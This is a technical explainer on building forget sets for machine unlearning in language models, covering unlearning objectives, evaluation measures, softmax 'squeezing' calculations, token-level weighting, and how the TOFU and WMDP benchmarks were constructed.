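# Constructing forget sets for machine unlearning in language models

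## What a forget set is and how unlearning uses it

Machine unlearning means removing information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, that information may be a private person's details, the text of a novel, or practical knowledge of dangerous viruses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the demand for unlearning to privacy laws in the European Union and California that let people request deletion of their data, to copyright in memorized books, and to the fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

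Most unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Developers train the model a little further so that it performs worse on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. The contents of the forget set matter because this training can target only what the set contains.

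### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

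$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=p_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot p_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots p_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only about 0.35. A model can know a fact well and still give any one sentence that states it a modest probability, since many other sentences state it too.

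Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, on the training text, which is the same as raising this product. Several unlearning methods lower the product again.

### The retrained model as the ideal

A model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data is not influenced by that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define successful unlearning by comparison with such a model. Write $D$ for the training data and $D_f$ for the part to forget. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield somewhat different models, so the definition compares distributions of models rather than single models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training on $D\setminus D_f$, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance.

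Almost no one can afford to retrain a large model for each unlearning request. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) add in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the training corpus is too large for developers to find every passage about a given target, so they would not know what to leave out even if they could pay for retraining.

Researchers can still build the ideal model on a small scale. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) one copy of a model on all of them and a second copy only on those the model should keep. The second copy shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the others.

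A model retrained without the forget set still answers questions about it. Yuan and colleagues put the forget-set questions to such a model and found that its answers overlapped considerably with the true ones, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, classed the answers to 74% of the questions as hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues see a legal risk, because a plausible falsehood about a real person may spread, and they doubt that developers should imitate such a model. Yoon and colleagues keep the retrained model as the standard because a model that refuses every question can appear to have forgotten perfectly while retaining all the knowledge. I think the two positions are compatible, because the retrained model defines what it means for the forget set to have no influence, and a company may still prefer its product to decline the question.

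### The training objective

Since retraining is out of reach, developers adjust the existing model by minimizing a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;D_f)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_r).$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set $D_f$, and the retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set $D_r$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form with an optional third term, which penalizes moving the parameters far from their starting values.

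For the retain loss, developers commonly use the ordinary prediction loss on $D_r$ or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original. Developers without the original training data must find a substitute for $D_r$ or drop the retain loss. The forget loss need not cover every token. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) marks "forget positions" in each example, such as the tokens of an answer, and does not apply the forget loss to the question.

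### The main unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its forget loss is the prediction loss with the sign changed,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the hope is that climbing back up the loss will roughly undo what the model learned from these examples. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. The probability of an answer can always go lower, and the method keeps pushing at full strength on answers that the model has already stopped giving. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent on its own soon drove the model's general performance to zero and left it producing gibberish.

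Gradient difference adds the prediction loss on the retain set $D_r$, so training minimizes $-L(D_f)+L(D_r)$, where $L$ is the average prediction loss and $D_f$ is the forget set. In the TOFU experiments, methods that also used a retain set did better than methods that used only the forget set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected ones:

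$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio starts at 1. As it falls towards 0, the loss flattens out, so an answer that has become unlikely changes the parameters less and less. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

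Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set. They replace each answer with a refusal (Maini and colleagues wrote 100 versions) and train on the new question-answer pairs in the ordinary way, together with the retain set.

Representation methods leave answer probabilities aside and disturb the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes between input and output. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the activations on forget-set tokens towards a fixed random vector and holds those on retain-set tokens near their original values. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ for a random direction and $c$ for a constant, the forget loss is

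$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert^2 .$$

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a variant with a less arbitrary target. They prompt the model to act as a novice and as an expert in some hazardous subject, subtract the expert activations from the novice ones, and steer along the difference. Both versions can use passages about the subject instead of questions with answers, which widens the choice of material for a forget set.

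### Three aims behind a forget set

A developer may want to remove the influence of particular documents, such as files that a company used without a licence. Those documents are then the forget set, and unlearning succeeds if the resulting model matches one retrained without them. The aim is to remove what the model gained from the files as well as their text. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorized worked solutions in mathematics. If those solutions made it better at mathematics in general, that gain should go too, unless a model retrained without them would have it anyway. By the same standard, the model may still state a fact from the deleted files if it could have learned the fact elsewhere. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this kind of removal.

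When the goal is instead to remove knowledge of a person or a domain, no one has a complete list of the documents the model learned it from. Someone also has to decide what that knowledge includes. Forgetting Stephen King, for example, could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations, and the forget set has to reflect that decision. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes a "real" forget set, which holds only verbatim training samples, from an "ideal" one, which adds paraphrases and logical consequences that may not appear in the training data. The ideal set is the relevant one for this goal, but no one can write all of it down.

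A publisher may ask only that the model stop reproducing a book word for word. A model that can still summarize the plot would meet that request, but not a request to remove knowledge of the book. For the publisher's request, the forget set can consist of the protected passages, and the natural test is whether the model continues them exactly.

*SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, distinguishes between removal and suppression. Removal takes the information out of the model, while suppression restricts what the model outputs, even though the information may still be inside. *SoK* suggests that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The forget loss alone does not show which of the two a developer has achieved, and the common measures often don't either.

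### How researchers measure forgetting

Unlearning evaluations measure completeness and collateral damage. Completeness is how much of the unwanted knowledge or text is gone, including any that the forget set did not list. Collateral damage is the unintended loss of other knowledge or abilities.

The most direct measure is the probability of the reference answer. Maini and colleagues use $p(y\mid x)^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers do not score low just for being long. Yuan and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but also call it "probability". For two tokens with probabilities 1 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the arithmetic mean is about 0.5, so "probability" scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

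ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's generated answer in the same order. One TOFU answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that ended the sentence with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, despite getting the only fact wrong. The score also doesn't reflect damage to the model's writing. Yuan and colleagues show an unlearned model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeats the word "work" over and over, and still scores 1.

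The truth ratio asks whether the model still prefers the truth. Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the correct answer and a set $A$ of five similar but false answers, and compute

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat y\in A}p(\hat y\mid x)^{1/|\hat y|}}{p(\tilde y\mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}} .$$

A model without the knowledge should assign about equal probability to true and false answers, which puts the ratio near 1. A low ratio means the knowledge is still there, even if the model no longer produces the original sentence. Maini and colleagues then use a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, and call the p-value "forget quality". A high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. When the task was to forget only two authors, none of their four baseline methods reached 0.05.

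To measure unlearning of a whole domain, researchers often use multiple-choice accuracy. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge have four options, so guessing yields 25%. The method of Li and colleagues cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. They checked for unintended losses with two general benchmarks, MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its performance in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, which contained nothing to distinguish hazardous virology from introductory virology.

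Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared test bench, compares eight unlearning methods on ten of the measures and describes the field as fragmented.

### Three ways to build the set

Maini and colleagues divide real unlearning into two problems, finding a forget set and then running an effective method on it, and say that TOFU addresses only the second. Developers who have to find the set themselves can do so in three ways. They can create an authored forget set by writing or collecting question-answer pairs or passages in advance, without consulting the model's outputs. They can create an elicited forget set by prompting the target model, the one that is to forget, and train against a fixed record of its answers. Or they can use resampling, which replaces the fixed set with new answers drawn from the current model at each stage of unlearning.

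Researchers disagree about what the forget set should match. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that it should match the model's own knowledge. A person who asks for deletion cannot see what the model has memorized, so an authored set may omit facts the model holds and include facts it never learned. They say this mismatch, which they call forget-set misalignment, causes both leaks that survive unlearning and needless damage to the rest of the model. To fix it, they propose eliciting what the model knows.

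Authored sets suit requests that concern documents, because the documents define the target regardless of what the model says about them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that elicitation does not establish which document taught the model a fact. An elicited set is also only as complete as the prompts used to produce it. The argument for resampling applies to both kinds of fixed set, because each describes the model as it was before unlearning began, and the answers the model favours may change during training. But generating text throughout training adds computation, and a resampled target is hard to review before training starts because it does not yet exist.

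## Which probabilities a forget loss changes

A model's probabilities for all possible answers to a question add up to one, so if gradient ascent makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. Which ones gain depends on the answers in the forget set and on what the model already tended to say. A short calculation shows how, and helps us judge whether an elicited set should work better than an authored one.

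### One step of gradient ascent

Suppose a question has only a few possible answers, and the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each answer $i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Let $w_i$ be the share of the forget examples for this question that contain answer $i$. These weights add up to one, and an answer missing from the forget set has weight zero. Gradient ascent minimizes the weighted log-probability

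$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\log p_i=\sum_i w_i z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $w_i-p_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(p_i-w_i).$$

An unlisted answer's logit rises by $\eta p_i$, in proportion to its probability. A listed answer's logit falls when its weight exceeds its probability, as it always does when the set lists only one answer.

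A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because the other logits have moved too. An answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each answer counted by its probability. For a small step, an unlisted answer gains when

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-\sum_j w_j p_j .$$

If the forget set lists only one answer, the most likely unlisted answer always gains probability, because no other logit rises more. Less likely answers may gain or lose probability.

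### Two wordings of one fact

Suppose a model is asked where a woman was born. It answers "She was born in Leeds" with probability 0.50 and "Leeds is her birthplace" with probability 0.30. It says it isn't sure with probability 0.15, and all other answers, treated as one, have probability 0.05. The first two answers state the same fact, so the model states that fact with probability 0.80.

Suppose the forget set lists only the first wording, and the step size is 1. The first step changes the four logits by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053. Dividing these by their sum, 0.935, gives the new probabilities. The table continues the calculation for four steps. Its last column shows the result if the set lists both wordings, weighted by their shares of the fact's total probability of 0.80, which are 0.625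 and 0.375.

| Steps | First wording | Second wording | Not sure | Other | Fact in total, first wording listed | Fact in total, both listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

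After three steps, the model almost never produces the listed sentence, so it would pass a test of that sentence alone. But it still states the fact with probability 0.79. A fourth step raises that probability to 0.87, higher than before unlearning began.

When the forget set lists both wordings, the fact's probability falls at every step, and most of the lost probability moves to the "not sure" answer, which reaches 0.31 after three steps. The probability of the first wording falls more slowly than before, to 0.35 instead of 0.04, so a developer who compared the two sets only on that wording would choose the worse set.

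The difference here comes from covering both wordings. The update depends only on the weights and the probabilities, so a person who thought of both wordings would get the same result as a program that collected them from the model. Elicitation is useful in practice because it may find wordings a writer would miss, in roughly the proportions in which the model uses them. The proportions matter less than the coverage. With equal weights on the two wordings, the fact's probability would be 0.68 after three steps, compared with 0.63.

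### A target the model almost never gives

An authored set can also list an answer that the model hardly ever produces, for example because it never learned the fact. Kim and colleagues tested this case in training. Suppose the listed answer has probability 0.001, the model's usual answer 0.80, and one other answer the remaining 0.199.

With step size 1, the target's logit falls by 0.999, almost the largest fall possible, and the usual answer's logit rises by 0.80. After one step, the target's probability is about 0.0002, the usual answer's is 0.88 and the other answer's is 0.12. The target lost less than 0.001 and the usual answer gained 0.08, nearly all of it from the other answer, which nobody had listed.

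Ordinary training takes larger steps when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, which makes sense because the prediction needs more correction. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the step but keeps its size, so it pushes hardest on the answers that are already least likely. If the listed answer had been the model's usual answer, with a probability of 0.80, its logit would have fallen by only 0.20.

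### Squeezing towards the likeliest answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the "squeezing effect". They derived the same logit update for a softmax classifier and proved that the target must lose probability and the most likely other output must gain it. If all outputs start with equal probability, the others share the gain equally. If one output dominates, it gains probability while nearly all the others lose it. The effect is also stronger when the target is already unlikely. Both tendencies follow from the inequality above, because $\sum_j p_j^2$ is large when one output dominates, and subtracting the probability of a rare target hardly reduces it.

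Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO was adapted, using language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to that of a rejected one. During training, however, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability moved to the tokens the model already rated most likely. The log-probability of these tokens, one taken at each position of the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

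They then ran an experiment that supports their explanation. Before DPO, they trained the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the model's first choices gained less. This is good evidence that the low probability of the target contributes to squeezing, though DPO also raises the probability of some responses, which gradient ascent does not. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) names machine unlearning as another setting where these negative updates occur.

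Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for squeezing in unlearning itself. They sampled answers to TOFU questions from a small Llama model and sorted them into three bands by probability. A second language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the original, and the most likely answers were the closest. During unlearning, gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probability of the top band at first. Gradient ascent later destroyed the model's output, but NPO kept probability on the likely paraphrases.

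In one example, the original answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, the probability score for that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." A model that had never seen this author might also guess English, so the example alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison with a retrained model, whose answers were considerably less similar to the originals than the NPO model's were.

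*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar "probability seesaw" in a Llama 2 model, where NPO made the second most likely token the most likely. In a Gemma model that had put nearly all its probability on the target token, suppressing the target instead spread probability over random tokens. Both results fit the calculation, because a strong runner-up can receive most of the gain, whereas many nearly equal alternatives will share it.

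The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) states that softmax can move probability but not remove it, and that some of the moved probability must go to answers with the same meaning. The first claim is certain, but the second depends on the forget set, because the "not sure" answer in the table gains most when the forget set lists both wordings. A real sentence has far more than two paraphrases, though, so it is hard to build a set that covers them all.

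### Training against the model's own answers

If a forget set should cover what the model says, the obvious way to build one is to sample answers from the model and train against all of them. At first, this has no effect on average. Let $y$ be a complete answer to question $q$, sampled from the current model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\big]
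=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid q)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(y\mid q)}{p_\theta(y\mid q)}
=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid q)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

The first equality comes from writing out the average and the derivative of the logarithm. The two probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. In the four-answer example, each answer is sampled in proportion to its probability, so $w_i=p_i$ and every logit change is likewise zero.

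The result requires unfiltered samples at temperature 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the model's distribution before sampling, and one above 1 flattens it. The result also requires the full log-probability of each answer. Dividing each answer's loss by its length gives short answers more influence, so the average is generally no longer zero.

A finite batch will not cancel exactly, so the model still moves, but in a direction set by chance. If developers keep using the same set, those samples come from the original model, $p_0$, and no longer from the current one. The average loss over a large set of this kind is

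$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\big]=-H(p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where the entropy $H(p_0)$ measures how spread out the original distribution was and does not change. Minimizing this loss means increasing the KL divergence from the original model. Nothing in it favours forgetting the birthplace over forgetting how to say "not sure". If developers sample again from the current model before every step, the average gradient is zero each time.

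Filtering supplies the missing direction. Suppose a developer keeps only the samples that state the fact, and let $P$ be the fact's total probability. Each wording then has weight $p_i/P$, and its logit changes by

$$\Delta z_i=-\eta\,p_i\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

In the example, $P$ is 0.80, which gives the weights 0.625 and 0.375 used in the table. The set works because someone has decided which samples express unwanted knowledge. If the model states the fact 99% of the time, almost every sample passes the filter, and the first steps are tiny because the kept samples differ little from unfiltered ones.

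Sampling at a low temperature also gives the update a direction, but not necessarily a useful one. At temperature 0.5, the first wording makes up about 68% of the samples and the second about 25%. The first wording's logit falls by 0.18, but the second's rises by 0.05 because its share of the samples is below its actual probability of 30%. Always taking the most likely answer again produces a forget set with one wording.

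Developers can also select samples by a score. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) proposes Partial Model Collapse, which raises the probability of selected samples instead of lowering it. Here too, the selection determines the direction of the change.

### What other forget losses change

NPO has the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight. Differentiating its loss with respect to $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives

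$$W=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Since $r$ starts at 1, $W=1$ at the first step, whether the answer's initial probability was 0.80 or 0.001. NPO therefore does not protect the model from an unlikely target at that step. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight drops to one half only after the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of about 59,000. A long answer can reach that point with a modest fall in probability at each token, but a one-token answer has to become almost impossible.

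Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies the loss on each token by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha=1$, a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual weight, starting from the first step. This limits the effect of training on tokens that are already unlikely, but it doesn't solve the problem of wordings that are missing from the forget set.

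Training towards a refusal reverses the sign of the update, so $\Delta z_i=\eta(w_i-p_i)$. The refusal's logit rises, and every other answer's logit falls in proportion to its probability, including wordings that nobody listed. If the "not sure" answer in the example were the training target, one step of size 1 would cut the fact's probability from 0.80 to 0.57. The choice of questions therefore matters more than the wording of the answers. However, refusals can spread. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain losses did not stop models trained this way from becoming ignorant about things they should still know.

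Yuan and colleagues propose another loss, which trains the model to predict each next token with probabilities as close to equal as possible over the whole vocabulary. This lowers the probability of every likely token at each position the loss covers, not only the token in the forget set.

These calculations do not apply to RMU, because its forget loss contains no answer probabilities. Training with RMU still changes the model's answers, but the softmax formula cannot predict which ones will become more likely.

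### From four answers to a real model

The example gives each answer its own logit and changes nothing else. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one question also alters the answers to others. Kim and colleagues estimate this effect with an inner product. For a gradient-ascent step on forget set $F$, the change in average prediction loss on some other set $D$ is

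$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the prediction loss on the two sets. If the gradients point in similar directions, forgetting $F$ also makes the model worse on $D$. This can help when $D$ contains paraphrases of the fact, and do harm when it contains things the model should keep. The estimate holds for a single small step and does not predict where a long training run will end.

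Parameter sharing also affects the probabilities of paraphrases of a listed answer. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowered the probabilities of its rephrasings, though more slowly. In a real model, two effects therefore act on an unlisted paraphrase. Softmax tends to raise its probability if it was already likely, and its similarity to the listed answer tends to lower it. Measurements like those of Li, Wang and colleagues are needed to tell which effect is larger.

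A real model also computes a separate set of logits for every token position, rather than one logit for a whole sentence, and the forget loss adds up the losses at each position. A sentence of thirty tokens with probability 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.001, but the listed token's logit at each position falls by only 0.20 times the step size, not by nearly the full step as in the earlier example. The large drops come at positions where the model would have written a different token.

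Li, Wang and colleagues applied the idea of coverage at this level. Instead of pushing down only the listed token at each position, their token method (BS-T) also targets the $k$ tokens that the model currently finds likeliest. It gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the listed token and divides $\lambda$ among those $k$ tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If their total probability is $P_k$, the logit of an unlisted token among them changes by

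$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{P_k}\right).$$

The method lowers the alternative's probability only if $\lambda$ is larger than $P_k$. Otherwise, it only slows the probability's rise. If the $k$ tokens cover the whole vocabulary and $\lambda$ is 1, the update is zero, which matches the result for unfiltered samples.

In the experiments, the likely alternatives steadily lost probability along with the listed answers. The overall improvement over NPO was small in some settings. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to forget 10% of TOFU, NPO and BS-T both scored 0.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, and a related method that trains against whole sampled answers scored 0.64. With only 1% to forget, NPO scored 0.44, BS-T 0.46 and the related method 0.49.

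### Applying the loss only to some tokens

Most tokens in a forget example don't contain the information to be forgotten. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words give the author's genre. A forget loss on the whole sentence also lowers the probability of "of" after "genre". This effect is small at first, because that probability is close to 1, but it grows as the word becomes less likely. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore apply the loss only to the tokens that contain the fact, or give those tokens more weight.

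*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides each forget example into unwanted words and general words and applies the forget loss to the unwanted ones. The hard part is telling them apart without labelling every example by hand. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) uses two assistant models trained on different parts of the data and selects tokens by the difference between the models' predictions. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) scores tokens by comparing predictions made with and without access to the forget set. It then trains only on tokens that score above a threshold or weights all tokens by their scores.

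The target model's own uncertainty is a signal that is easier to obtain. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. Entropy is low where one word is nearly certain, as after "in the genre", and high where several names or genres are plausible. They compared this weighting with six others on TOFU, using labels that marked the core of each answer. They scored each weighting by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fact-bearing token receives a higher weight than a randomly chosen structural one. Their weighting beat the others by at least 0.06. The best weighting based only on the listed token's probability scored 0.66. WGA and a token-level version of NPO did no better than chance, which is 0.5.

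WGA's result shows that giving unlikely tokens less weight to protect the model can conflict with focusing on the tokens that state the fact. WGA gives the most weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently, which are mostly function words and words repeated from the question.

According to *SHRED* (2026), the information-bearing tokens in a memorized passage, such as names, still tend to be less probable than the others, even when the model assigns high probability to every token. A method that ranks tokens within a passage should therefore cope better with heavy memorization than one with a fixed cut-off.

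Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the distinction through the retain set. A token belongs to the fact if the model can forget it and still perform almost as well as possible on the retain set. For token $i$ they define the conflict

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^\star+\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\Big],$$

where $R$ is the retain loss, $R^\star$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^{\,i}$ the forget loss on that token and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can reach. A name that appears only in the forget set should have a low conflict, and "of" a high one. The forget loss needs a floor for this definition to work, so the authors use a bounded version of gradient ascent.

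Calculating $\kappa_i$ directly would take a separate training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a simple scoring function on the model's hidden activations during unlearning, and limit the share of tokens it can select. They prove that the ideal version of this procedure selects only fact-bearing tokens if those tokens separate cleanly from the rest. On TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real-world entities, their method balanced forgetting and retention better than the alternatives they tried, and its scores matched the labelled answers more closely.

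The proof assumes the clean separation, but in practice the separation depends on the retain set. If no retain example uses a common medical term, removing that term appears to do no harm, and the method may treat it as part of the secret. The WMDP retain set had the same weakness in virology.

Token selection reduces collateral damage, but at every selected position, the softmax still shifts the probability removed from one token to others. If the loss covers only "Historical Fiction", the probability may shift to "historical novels". One version of *SHRED* lowers only the memorized token's probability. The other, meant for removing knowledge rather than exact text, also lowers the rest of the "nucleus", the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Both versions keep the original predictions at all other positions.

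Applying the loss only to selected tokens can also weaken one of the ways that unlearning makes a paraphrase more likely. A loss on the whole sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa lowers the probability of her name at the start. This makes an opening such as "She" more likely, which leads into a different sentence with the same fact. A loss only on "English" doesn't directly change the probability of the opening. However, it lowers the probability of "English" after the words that precede it in the original sentence, and affects its probability after "She mainly writes in" only through the parameters that the two sentences share.

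## Forget sets written or collected in advance

Someone who wants information deleted from a model can usually say what it is. For example, a publisher knows which books it owns, and a woman whose medical history leaked knows what was in it. An authored forget set is written or collected using that knowledge.

The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody can tell from a model's answers what should be removed. Suppose a model has memorized forty facts about a retired teacher, and she objects to two of them. Questioning the model might reveal all forty, but only she can identify the two she wants removed.

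A set fixed in advance is also easy to inspect. A lawyer or a biologist can read it before training starts and remove whatever doesn't belong. After training, anyone can check the model's answers against the same set. Researchers can also run several methods on one set and attribute differences in results to the methods. This would be harder if each model generated its own forget set, because the text would vary too.

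A forget set written or collected in advance depends on its author choosing the right text, which is easy if the author invented the facts and much harder if the target is a whole field of science.

### Inventing the facts

Maini and colleagues built TOFU so that they would know exactly where the model had learned each fact. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, because they expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for information that is rare in the training data. With a real person, nobody can be sure that the training data doesn't also mention her elsewhere.

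TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. For each author, GPT-4 was given attributes chosen in advance, including place and year of birth, gender, genre and the parents' occupations. It then made up a name and an award and wrote the questions and answers. GPT-4 was instructed to write detailed answers that make sense on their own and to include the author's full name in every question.

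Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for 50 authors with a generic prompt. It gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These patterns could carry information from existing training data into the set, giving the model a second source for facts that were supposed to have only one. The researchers therefore chose the attributes by hand and took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books.

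Next, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs for five passes through the data, so that the models would contain the facts to be unlearned. Llama's ROUGE-L score on samples from the set rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87. The starting scores were well above zero even though neither model had been trained on these authors before, probably because the answers repeat many words from the questions.

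Unlearning begins only then. The forget set contains the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 pairs, and the other authors form the retain set. The researchers also know what is close to the forget set, so they can measure damage at increasing distances from it. When they used gradient difference to make Llama unlearn ten authors, its ROUGE-L scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for facts about the world.

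*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. One limitation of TOFU is that its forget set matches the model's knowledge exactly, because the model learned every listed fact during fine-tuning and only from the listed sentences. When a model learns about a real person in its original training, the data may contain the same details in a dozen wordings, or the model may miss half of them. Maini and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately because it lets them train the comparison model with little compute. They also cover only requests to forget everything about a person, and leave partial requests, such as forgetting two facts about the teacher and keeping the other thirty-eight, to later work.

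### Collecting text on a dangerous subject

A forget set can't consist of invented facts when the target is knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. For WMDP, experts had to decide which parts of biology and computing are dangerous, then find text that covers them.

Li and colleagues started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. For a biological attack, the steps run from choosing an agent to designing, building, testing and releasing it. For a cyberattack, they run from gathering information about the target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. The experts then listed the subfields relevant to these steps.

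Within those subfields, they distinguished three levels of hazard. The lowest is basic science, which should stay in the model. The highest is instructions for an actual weapon, which are the most dangerous but can't be included in a public dataset. Li and colleagues targeted the middle level, which is knowledge an attacker would need on the way to developing a weapon, hoping that removing it would also reduce the danger from the highest level. They favoured offensive over defensive knowledge because a model that had unlearned safety protocols would be less useful to legitimate laboratories.

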